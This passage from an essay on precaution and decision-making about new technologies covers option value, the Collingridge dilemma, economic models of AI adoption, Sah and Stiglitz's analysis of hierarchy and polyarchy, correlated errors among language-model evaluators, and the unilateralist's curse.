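| Real false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms, all in the United States, led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of irradiated food, extra planting of maize against a crop disease, and a vaccination programme against swine flu.

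The 4 false alarms among the 88 cases can't show how often precaution errs, because the 88 were not a sample of precautionary measures. Critics may have chosen the most striking cases, and they could hardly have listed medicines that firms never developed because of the rules. The result also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. If we count only the 4 false alarms and the 28 real risks, one alarm in eight was false. If all 32 unsettled cases involved regulation and proved harmless, the share would be 36 in 64, or more than half.

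Safety is also hard to prove. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A ban can also end the exposure that would have provided evidence. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but still conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards. Their review discredits many of the critics' examples, but it cannot support a general claim about how often precaution goes wrong.

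The swine flu case shows how a precaution can have unforeseen effects of its own. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have kept the choice open, but the minutes of the meeting record no real discussion of the idea. There was no epidemic, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease, which appeared to be several times more common among vaccinated people.

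Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time, but they conclude that large-scale measures need particular care because of "unknown unknowns". One national programme exposed tens of millions of people to the same unforeseen side effect within a few months.

### Who needs the power to stop

Precaution requires somebody with the power to stop a technology. Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration* leaves precaution to states "according to their capabilities", so each government decides what to restrict. That can be enough when harm stays within a country's borders, as with asbestos, but not when it reaches everyone, as with CFCs.

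Stopping everyone does not always require a single ruler. In Coleman's model, when five members must all agree before anything goes ahead, each has full power to prevent it. If ten countries each had a veto over the release of a technology, its release would have to wait until the most cautious one agreed.

But the effect of a veto depends on what happens when the group fails to agree. If nobody may release the technology without permission, a veto holds it back. But if anyone may release it until the group imposes a ban, one member can veto the ban and leave others free to release it. Coleman's farmers would never stop polluting their stream if every one of them had to consent to stopping. A veto therefore works as a precaution only if nobody may proceed without permission and somebody enforces that rule. Enforcement can fail, as it did for Whitney, whose legal right to stop other makers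 of cotton gins did him little good.

Taleb and colleagues would reduce the need for enforcement by putting up barriers that keep harm local, so that people can experiment separately and learn from each other's failures. They also recommend many small, unrelated interventions over one large one, because harm tends to grow faster than its cause. For example, a fall from ten metres does more than ten times the damage of a fall from one metre. Precaution favours distributed control where such barriers are possible, but they are much harder to build around a gas or a design that anyone can copy.

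Jonas wondered whether a benign tyranny might be necessary to make people respect the limits of nature, and whether its rulers might have to deceive the public. Dinneen thinks Jonas meant these passages as warnings, to frighten people into changing voluntarily before change was forced on them. Dinneen also cites Marianna Gensabella Furnari, who finds the appeal to deception self-contradictory because it uses coercion to impose a responsibility that should come from freedom.

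A worldwide enforcer would also have to pass Steel's consistency test. A body that could stop a technology everywhere could make the same mistake everywhere, and might use its power to make itself impossible to remove. Such lock-in would be an irrecoverable loss for everyone, which is the kind of harm the ruin argument is meant to prevent.

Suppose an uncontrolled technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing ruin, and a worldwide enforcer would reduce this to 2 per cent. If the enforcer has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total chance of irrecoverable loss falls from 10 to about 7 per cent. If the chance of tyranny is 10 per cent, the total rises to about 12 per cent. These odds are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, but anyone who proposes an enforcer as a precaution has to consider both dangers.

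An enforcer is less dangerous if it can block a technology but cannot use it. A drug regulator, for example, can keep a medicine off the market but cannot make one. A body that also controlled the technology could use it against the people it was restraining. A regulator that can only block could still do great harm by refusing something as valuable as the Haber-Bosch process. But the argument for precaution supports only the power to block, so a different argument is needed for letting the same body go ahead with the technology itself.

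## The value of waiting, and who is able to wait

Anyone who can block a technology can also delay it. Delay can be worthwhile even for someone who expects the technology to do more good than harm, because they may learn while waiting whether they are right.

The technology that is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 60 is worth 20 on average if released now. Suppose the leader can wait one period and learn which it will be, and that the delay reduces any later gain or loss by a tenth. If the technology is good, the leader releases it and society gains 90. If it is bad, the leader withholds it and the result is 0. Waiting is therefore worth 45 on average (½ × 90 + ½ × 0), which is 25 more than releasing it at once.

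### What a plain average leaves out

Two papers published in 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, established that an irreversible option looks better than it is when its expected benefits are calculated without accounting for information that will arrive later. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* uses the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. It shows that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't dislike risk.

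Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument using the example of a piece of land that its owner can preserve or develop in either of two periods. Development cannot be undone, and the owner learns the true benefits at the start of the second period.

1. If the owner develops now, the land stays developed, so its second-period value is simply the average benefit of developed land.
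2. If the owner preserves now, they can choose again after learning the truth. The second-period value is then the average of whichever option turns out better in each case.
3. An analyst who ignores the learning works out the average benefit of each option first, and then picks the higher average.
4. The average of the best results is never lower than the best of the average results. The difference is the option value.

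In the running example, a leader who waited but learned nothing could still release the technology, for a gain of 90 or a loss of 54, which is worth 18 on average. A leader who learned the truth would get 45 on average, so the option value is 27. Delay lowers the value of a blind release from 20 to 18, and subtracting this loss of 2 from the option value leaves the net advantage of 25.

That advantage remains even if the delay is fairly long or the study fairly poor. If each period of delay reduces the value by a tenth, the leader could wait eight periods and still do better than by releasing now. If a one-period study would expose only half of all bad technologies, waiting would be worth 31.5, and it would break even with immediate release if the study exposed about 7 per cent of them. If the study could expose none, waiting would only lose value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter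 in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if ignorance cannot be resolved. Waiting is therefore less useful for effects that nobody has imagined, since nobody knows what to study.

Waiting is also worth much less if people can reverse the release. If they could withdraw a bad technology after a fifth of the damage, releasing now would be worth 44, almost as much as waiting. Waiting can have irreversible effects too. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where postponing controls avoids unrecoverable costs but allows irreversible warming. The leader of 1912 had a similar problem, because a better decision later would not have helped anyone who starved during the delay.

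*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another. Its practical importance is less clear. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, uncertainty justified more conservation but affected the decision much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the benefits to the rest of the world.

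### Collingridge's dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people usually cannot get the information they need by waiting. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains his dilemma. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to choose the controls. The effects become clear only as people build the technology, use it widely and adjust their lives to it. By then, many people have an interest in keeping it and resist control.

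Taken literally, this would make successful control impossible, but the article argues that the record since the 1970s shows otherwise. Many new technologies do harm through familiar flows of material and energy, which people can trace without understanding the rest of the technology. A chemist in 1912 could in principle have measured how much nitrogen washed off a test field, but might not have guessed what it would do downstream. Control has also worked fairly well for civil aviation and nuclear power, where competent organisations manage a limited number of facilities or standard designs.

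Control often came late even in the successful cases. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, and this was tolerable only because the damage was not sudden or irreversible. According to the article, control is harder when harm works through a newly discovered mechanism, as with CFCs and ozone, or depends on how people respond to the technology. For example, testing Whitney's cotton gin in a workshop would not have shown how it would affect the demand for enslaved labour.

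### How fast to adopt

Economists have recently built models of this problem, mostly with artificial intelligence in mind. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous, in which case a disaster will occur at some unknown time. Each sector using it by then may be unable to switch back, and the damage it suffers grows with the technology's power. The longer society goes without a disaster, the safer the technology seems. Adoption by more sectors does not speed up this learning.

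A sector should then switch as soon as:

*extra output now > current chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if that happens*

The longer a technology is used without a disaster, the less likely it is to be dangerous, and the extra output from using it grows over time, so sectors should adopt it gradually, starting with the least dangerous. In one illustration, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive if it is, and half the sectors using it could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

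Faster growth in a technology can justify slower adoption, because the technology would also do more damage in a disaster, and a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage is small compared with the sector's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. Part of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so adopting it brings no gain at first.

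Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that society may learn about harm only by using the technology. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering in the first that a technology is harmful equals the share of society that adopts it then. To apply this model to the running example, we assume the technology is equally likely to produce the gain of 100 in each period or the loss in each period, and we count the second period at nine-tenths of its value. The table shows how much of society should adopt the technology in the first period. The last column instead assumes that by the second period a laboratory will reveal whether the technology is harmful, even if no one has adopted it.

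| Possible loss per period | Learning only through use, release reversible | Learning only through use, release irreversible | Laboratory reveals the truth, release irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 60 | Everyone | 87% | Nobody |
| 110 | Everyone | 45% | Nobody |
| 150 | Everyone | Nobody | Nobody |

When release is irreversible and the possible loss is 60, everyone should wait if laboratory research can show whether the technology is safe. If people can learn this only by using the technology, most of society should adopt it at once. Learning through use can even justify releasing a technology that looks harmful on average. With a possible loss of 110, the average result is −5 per period, but releasing the technology to 45 per cent of society is still worthwhile because it may show that the technology is safe for everyone. If release is reversible,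 some release is worthwhile for possible losses of up to 190.

Gans points out that laboratories can find the direct effects of a technology but not those that emerge as people adapt to it. For example, generative AI might weaken students' motivation by making their work harder to assess, but it might also give them new ways to learn. Using a technology does not always reveal its effects either. People used CFCs for decades before anyone suspected that they damaged the ozone layer. Gans's model also assumes that damage is proportional to the number of users. If even a small trial could cause an irrecoverable loss for everyone, limiting use to 45 per cent of society would give little protection.

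In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. They consider a firm that knows at least as much as the regulator but cares too little about harm to others, or too much about its own gains. In their solution, the regulator caps how far the firm may scale up the technology by each date and adjusts the cap as new information arrives. It sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, society does not lose, because a firm more willing to take risks than society would hold back only after weighing what it knows. No other policy has a better worst case across all possible ways for the firm to learn and all the preferences the model allows.

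Under such a cap, the regulator can stop the firm without needing the power to proceed. But the model has only one firm and assumes that the firm obeys. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone could enforce them.

### Who is able to wait

So far, we have assumed that no one releases the technology while the leader waits. Now suppose that a rival will release it during the delay with probability 0.8. Society would then face the same even odds of gaining 100 or losing 60 as under immediate release by the leader. With this risk, waiting is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 45, or 25, and its advantage over immediate release falls from 25 to 5.

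A developer that cares only about its own results has even less reason to wait. Suppose whoever releases the technology first gets the whole gain or suffers the whole loss. For the developer, waiting is then worth only 0.2 × 45 = 9, while releasing now is worth 20. It would wait only if the chance of being beaten were below about 56 per cent. Several developers in this position may race to release a technology that each would rather study first.

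This is the strongest link between caution and concentrated control, because a leader without rivals keeps the full advantage of 25. But the leader gets that advantage from the power to stop others, which means a regulator that could only block would preserve it too. So would an agreement among developers, if each could be sure the others would keep it.

One party has sometimes held back while others went ahead. Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that in 1996 the United States barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Private funders continued, some states put in their own money, and the research went on at home and abroad. The American government also tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, but code was too easy to copy and move across borders.

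Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. A 1995 treaty banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle, and countries have shown little interest in them since. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. But to be useful, a delay only has to last until people have learned what they were waiting to learn.

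Being able to stop a technology later has option value, but it may also require preparation now. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build the capacity to regulate advanced AI while its future is still uncertain. Governments may lock in bad rules by acting too early, or lose the chance to act effectively by waiting too long.

### Whether a sole holder would wait and learn

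Being able to wait does not help society if the person in control does not want to. A sole owner who would bear only a tenth of any loss would value immediate release at 47 and waiting at 45, and so would release the technology at once, even without a rival. In this example, the owner would wait only if they bore more than a sixth of the loss.

Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem in their model. Each sector has a single representative firm with no rival to race, but the firm still adopts the technology too early because it does not bear the full damage. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, because a use such as spreading disinformation can be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct both the timing and the order, but a regulator would need to know a great deal about the damage in each one. A single tax on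 every sector could slow adoption but could not change the order. A regulator with less information could let the safer sectors choose freely and keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until it seemed safe enough.

Making owners pay for the harm they cause would also give them a reason to wait. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability after the fact often works better than restrictions in advance. But no firm could pay for the ruin of a society, and an absolute ruler would not have to pay.

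A sole holder who waits may still learn too little. If the important effects appear only through wide use, keeping a technology in one laboratory lets the holder decide later but provides little information for that decision. Suppose the holder's study would identify only a quarter of bad technologies. Waiting would then be worth just under 25, no better than in the earlier case, where the leader would have learned the whole truth but had an 80 per cent chance of being beaten by a rival.

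A limited release could provide more information, and Gans argues for such experiments in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* as an alternative to pausing AI development. But somebody has to keep the release limited, and that may be harder than withholding the technology from everyone. If 45 per cent of society has a technology that seems to be working well, the other 55 per cent will want it too.

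## How the errors of one or several decision-makers combine

Somebody eventually has to decide whether to release the technology, and may reject a good one or accept a bad one. When several people judge the same technology, the rule for combining their judgments affects which of these mistakes society makes more often.

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Sah and Stiglitz set out a simple model of such rules. All the evaluators want the same thing, and they err only because their judgment is imperfect. They cannot pass on everything they know, so each reports only a yes or a no.

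### Two evaluators

Suppose each evaluator accepts a given project with probability p, and one evaluator's mistakes are independent of the other's.

Under parallel approval, the project goes ahead if either evaluator accepts it. The first accepts it with probability p. If the first rejects it, which has probability 1 − p, the second may still accept it, again with probability p. The project therefore goes ahead with probability p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). Under series approval, both must accept the project, which happens with probability p².

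The difference between the two approval probabilities is 2p(1 − p), which is positive unless the evaluators always give the same answer. Parallel approval therefore accepts more good projects than series approval, but also more bad ones.

In this example, the technology is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a loss of L, and each evaluator accepts 60 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones. If L is 100, the average result under parallel approval is ½ × 0.84 × 100 − ½ × 0.36 × 100, or 24.

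| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Average result if L = 100 | Average result if L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel approval | 84% | 36% | 24 | −48 |
| Lone evaluator | 60% | 20% | 20 | −20 |
| Series approval | 36% | 4% | 16 | 8 |

Parallel approval is best on average when L is 100, and series approval when L is 500. Someone who mainly fears an irrecoverable loss might prefer series approval in both cases, because it accepts only a ninth as many bad projects.

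Sah and Stiglitz call parallel approval a "polyarchy" and compare it to a market, where one firm may take up an idea that another has turned down. They call series approval a "hierarchy" and compare it to a bureaucracy, where an idea has to get past every level. The name "hierarchy" can mislead, because no single ruler is in charge when either evaluator can stop a project but neither can proceed alone. Under parallel approval, either evaluator can proceed without the other's consent, so only a lone evaluator has the power both to go ahead with a project and to stop it.

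A society can also let projects go ahead unless somebody objects. A draft of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) shows that if one objection is enough to stop a project, its chances of going ahead are the same as under series approval. But the evaluators then have to tell each other what they have rejected. Parallel approval needs no such coordination, so a society is likely to have it if nobody organises anything.

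### When each arrangement does better

Parallel and series approval lead to the same decision when the evaluators agree. When they disagree, parallel approval accepts the project and series approval rejects it. As Sah and Stiglitz point out, the choice therefore depends on whether projects that divide the evaluators are worth having on average.

In the example, the evaluators disagree about 48 per cent of good projects and 32 per cent of bad ones. Accepting all of these disputed projects adds ½ × 0.48 × 100 − ½ × 0.32 × L, or 24 − 0.16L, to the average result, which is a gain if L is below 150. At exactly 150, all three arrangements yield 15.

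More generally, let g and b be the probabilities that an evaluator accepts a good and a bad project. If good and bad projects are equally common, parallel approval does better when

*100 × g(1 − g) > L × b(1 − b)*

With L at 100, the stakes are equal and the condition becomes (g − b)(1 − g − b) > 0. Evaluators with any skill accept good projects more often than bad ones, so g − b is positive and the condition reduces to g + b < 1. This means the evaluators must be more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one, as they are in the example, where g + b is 0.8. A second review is therefore more useful for rejected projects when evaluators are strict, and for accepted projects when they are lenient.

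The larger the share of good projects, the stronger the case for parallel over series approval. L also has to include the harm to everyone, which a firm weighing its own profits might not count. Sah and Stiglitz leave out the effects of one organisation's decisions on others, but note that these may strengthen the case for hierarchy.

### Where the lone decision-maker stands

The acceptance probabilities under parallel and series approval add up to p(2 − p) + p², which is 2p. The lone evaluator's probability, p, is therefore exactly halfway between them. Since this holds for good and bad projects alike, the lone evaluator's average result is also halfway: 20 lies between 24 and 16, and −20 lies between −48 and 8. A lone decision-maker can never do better than both of the other arrangements. (This is our own inference from the model's formulas, not a result that Sah and Stiglitz report.)

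The inference holds only if the evaluators are equally good and a second review takes no extra time or money. It follows directly from the formulas when the evaluators are independent. It also holds when they are correlated, because the chance that at least one of two people says yes plus the chance that both do always equals the sum of their separate chances.

Human error alone does not justify giving one person both the power to proceed and the power to block. If the possible loss is small, it is better to let a second person proceed as well, and if it is large, it is better to give a second person a veto. Relying on a single evaluator is a compromise for a society that does not know whether the possible loss is small or large.

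### When nobody can tell good from bad

Evaluators who cannot foresee a technology's effects may be no more likely to accept a good project than a bad one. In that case g equals b, and the average result is the probability of acceptance multiplied by the average value of a project. The arrangement of decision-makers then affects the average result only by changing the probability of acceptance.

Suppose ten evaluators each toss a coin. Parallel approval accepts 99.9 per cent of projects and series approval accepts 0.1 per cent.

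| Possible loss | Value of the average project | Ten evaluators, parallel approval | Ten evaluators, series approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +20 | +19.98 | +0.02 |
| 500 | −200 | −199.8 | −0.2 |

Having many people who can each approve a project helps if the average project is good, and having many who can each veto it helps if the average project is bad. But the evaluators contribute nothing in either case, because society could get 20 by releasing everything without review when L is 60, and 0 by refusing everything when L is 500. A dispute about who should decide is then a dispute about whether such technologies do more good than harm on average.

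In the earliest version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) assume that the average project is not profitable and conclude that parallel approval cannot beat series approval if evaluators cannot tell good projects from bad. They argue from common experience that bad ideas are plentiful, good ones are scarce, and the worst projects lose far more than the best ones gain. This is plausible for business proposals in general, but less clearly true of something like the Haber-Bosch process, which everyone could see would produce food.

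A little skill does not change these results much. Suppose evaluators accept 60 per cent of good projects and 55 per cent of bad ones, with L at 500. Series approval can make the average result positive, but it takes 19 evaluators, who together would accept about six of every 100,000 good projects. Where foresight is poor, vetoes protect people mostly by stopping nearly all projects.

### Committees

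Rules that require some but not all evaluators to agree fall between parallel and series approval. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied committees of n members in which a project needs at least k votes. The probability that a committee accepts a project is the sum, for every j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n.

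For five members with the same abilities as before, the results are as follows.

| Votes needed | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Average result if L = 100 | If L = 500 | If L = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 67% | 16 | −119 | −1,631 |
| 2 | 91% | 26% | 33 | −20 | −611 |
| 3 | 68% | 6% | 31 | 20 | −111 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.7% | 17 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.03% | 4 | 4 | 3 |

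The best rule requires two votes when L is 100, three when it is 500 and all five when it is 5,000. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the worse the projects are, the more agreement a committee should require. Majority rule is best in the special case where projects are worth nothing on average and members are equally prone to both mistakes. As a committee grows, the number of votes it requires should grow too, but by less than the number of new members. If one vote is always enough, each new member makes a bad project more likely to be approved, a danger that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

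*The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* (2001) concludes that approval purely in parallel or purely in series is usually inefficient. Mixed forms can do better. For example, two teams of two, in which both members must agree but either team can approve a project, accept 59 per cent of good projects, almost as many as a lone evaluator, but only 8 per cent of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz loosely compare this to a market of firms, each with its own internal checks. With enough layers of this kind, or a large enough committee, errors would disappear almost entirely, and only the cost of so many evaluations prevents this.

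A committee that decides by majority counts as one decision-maker, as a parliament does, so these results support consulting many judges, which is compatible with concentrated control. The leader of 1912 could poll five advisers and follow the rule in the table. Sah and Stiglitz consider a similar objection, that a hierarchy can always decentralise itself and so can never do worse than a polyarchy. They reply that someone with the right to intervene also has an obligation to do so when circumstances call for it, so a decentralised hierarchy is equivalent to a polyarchy only if those at the top firmly commit themselves not to intervene. Nobody can hold an absolute ruler to a promise to follow the advisers' vote.

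### Shared blind spots

A second opinion is worth much less if it repeats the mistakes of the first. Suppose the second evaluator copies the first one's verdict on half of all projects and judges the rest independently. With L at 500, the average result under series approval falls from 8 to −6, so refusing every project would be better. With L at 100, the average under parallel approval falls from 24 to 22.

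Adding more members does not solve this. *SoK*, a 2026 paper on economic infrastructure for AI agents, gives a formula for the effective size of a committee. If every pair of members has errors with correlation ρ, the share of mistaken votes among n members varies as much as it would among n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent members. With a correlation of 0.5, ten members are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and no committee can be equivalent to more than two.

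Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, added shared errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model. As the correlation approaches 1, a committee of fixed size behaves like a single member, however many votes it requires. They also collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truthfulness of answers. Models from different families had underlying error correlations of about 0.6 on average. Repeated answers from the same model were nearly identical.

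If evaluators are right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are correlated within the range that Li and Hai measured, even an infinitely large committee voting by majority would make between 21 and 90 per cent as many errors as a single evaluator. Choosing the right number of required votes still reduced losses from errors by about 13 per cent compared with majority rule, and allowing for correlation brought the total reduction to about 16 per cent. Language models may share more training and habits than human regulators do, so these figures do not carry over to people, but correlated errors also limit the benefit of adding members to a human committee.

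Shared errors are especially likely with effects that nobody has imagined. Ten agencies assessing CFCs separately in 1950 would all have missed the danger to the ozone layer. In the coin-tossing example, the arrangement determined how often the evaluators said yes because they were ignorant but guessed independently. It makes no difference if evaluators are ignorant in the same way and reason alike.

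### Costs, delay and better judges

Reviews also take money and time. In the example, parallel approval needs 1.6 reviews per project on average, because the second evaluator sees only what the first rejects. Series approval needs 1.4, because the second evaluator sees only what the first accepts. If each review costs 2, the lone evaluator does best when L is between 135 and 160, because the gains from the other arrangements are smaller than the cost of the extra reviews. This range is narrow, and for a technology that changes a whole society, the cost of a review is likely tiny compared with the stakes.

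Delay may matter more. Suppose a second review takes one period and reduces any later gain or loss by a tenth. With L at 100, the value of series approval falls from 16 to 14.4, since every project it accepts has waited. The value of parallel approval falls only from 24 to 23.6. Sah and Stiglitz note that a committee whose members evaluate a project at the same time avoids most of this delay.

The case for a single decision-maker is much stronger if one person is a far better judge than the rest. Suppose an expert accepts 90 per cent of good projects and 5 per cent of bad ones, while the only other evaluator accepts the usual 60 and 20 per cent.

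| Arrangement | Average result if L = 100 | Average result if L = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| Either can proceed | 36 | −12 |
| Both must agree | 26.5 | 24.5 |

Letting the expert decide alone gives the best result when L is between about 32 and 900. Above 900, adding the weaker judge's veto improves the result. But somebody must first identify the expert. With L at 100, a society that could not tell which judge was the expert and picked one at random would average about 31, again halfway between the two shared arrangements. People can recognise a good judge of loans or medicines by past results, but few people have a record of judging technologies that change whole societies.

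### Evaluators who adjust to the rules

The comparison so far assumes that evaluators are equally strict under every arrangement. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in the published version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, stress that the arrangement affects the errors individuals make as well as how those errors combine. Someone whose acceptance is final has reason to be stricter than someone whose acceptance another person will check. Under parallel approval, an evaluator may also receive a project because someone else rejected it, which is a reason to doubt it.

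This can reverse the earlier advice. In a worked example with equal gains and losses, Sah and Stiglitz find that parallel approval does better when most projects are bad, because each evaluator sets a standard so high that no bad project can pass, and good projects then benefit from a second chance. But the example assumes that errors of judgment have a known maximum size, and nobody can set a standard that excludes every harmful technology without knowing what the harm might be.

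Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2021), in *Context and Aggregation*, tested the model in a laboratory with 176 participants, who judged pictures of a circle. The circle's size and position determined whether accepting the picture would earn or lose points. After 100 practice rounds alone, participants judged 200 more pictures, alone or in pairs under one of several arrangements. The table gives the results for the last 50 rounds in Sah and Stiglitz's basic arrangements.

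| Arrangement | Pictures accepted | Good ones wrongly rejected, as a share of all decisions | Bad ones wrongly accepted, as a share of all decisions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel approval | 60% | 2% | 12% | 86% |
| Lone evaluator | 47% | 7% | 6% | 87% |
| Series approval | 37% | 14% | 4% | 82% |

In the laboratory, as predicted, decentralised structures accepted more projects, missing fewer good ones but taking on more bad ones. Christensen and colleagues report that an earlier study by Csaszar found the same pattern in how mutual funds choose stocks. Lone evaluators in the laboratory were right more often than the halfway result implies, by about three percentage points, but this gap could be due to chance.

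Participants under series approval changed both how strict they were and how well they told good pictures from bad. Those under parallel approval generally changed neither, although in theory they had reason to become stricter. They had 200 rounds to adjust, far more practice than anyone gets at releasing a transformative technology.

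## When any one of many can act alone

Parallel approval can arise without anyone planning it. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, for example, but it took only one. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance that someone wrongly takes a harmful step rises with the number of well-meaning agents who can act alone.

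### How the curse works

Bostrom and colleagues imagine N agents who each want to take a step only if it would do good overall. None of them knows the step's true value, so each estimates it with some random error. If the step is harmful and each agent has a probability p of judging it good, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 10 per cent, the probability that at least one agent acts is 41 per cent with five agents and 88 per cent with twenty.

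The harm arises because the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts, even though none of these agents is selfish or reckless and their errors average zero. The winner's curse in auctions is a similar effect, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

The chance of a mistake depends on how harmful the step is. The table's figures hold if errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

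| True value of the step | One agent acts | At least one of five acts | At least one of twenty acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

People rarely mistake a disaster for a benefit if their errors are small compared with the disaster. But if errors were three times as large, a step truly worth −3 would go ahead as often as the table shows for a step worth −1. The curse is therefore most dangerous for technologies whose effects people can barely estimate.

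The model also assumes that errors are independent. Extra agents add no danger if they all make the same error, as assessors of CFCs would have in 1950.

Vetoes have the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic estimate then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good resolution harmful, the Council would lose 41 per cent of its good resolutions. (Real vetoes often reflect national interests too, which the model leaves out.)

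### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Anyone who can take or block a step alone, and who cares about the common good, should become less willing to do so, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts or blocks too often. They describe several ways to achieve this.

The agents can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who the others are, they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as with a recipe for a weapon.

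An agent can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if nobody else acts, so it should estimate the step's value assuming that all the others judged it not worth taking. Suppose steps are worth zero on average and vary as much as the agents' errors in estimating them. Each of two agents should then act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. With four agents, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 from 50 to 9 per cent, while the chance that somebody takes a step worth +1 falls only from almost 100 to 94 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually make such calculations.

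Finally, agents can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, a policy of "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and act accordingly. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. The pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

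Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the curse. With five agents who each have a 10 per cent chance of error, that rule lowers the chance of a harmful step from 41 to 10 per cent, and a majority vote lowers it to 0.9 per cent. The curse is thus a good argument against letting each of many people proceed alone, but it gives little support for leaving the decision to one person when a vote is possible.

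A vote also raises the question of who should take part. If three countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere, and two of them favoured it, most of the people affected might still be opposed. Some countries might lack the means because they had decided against developing them, so a vote limited to countries able to act would be biased towards acting. A country that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote that binds the others.

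### Whether people correct for the curse

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested how people behave when any member of a group can impose an outcome on everyone. The researchers ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In every case, the people who could act shared a goal but had different information.

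People usually imposed the outcome too often. They tended to act whenever their own information made the outcome look slightly better than the alternative, even if others might know more. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad result reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of one of the games, shows how this works. One of two boxes, A or B, holds a prize. The group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member privately receives a clue pointing to one box, along with the chance, from 51 to 100 per cent, that the clue is right. The larger the group, the stronger a clue should be before anyone insists on B.

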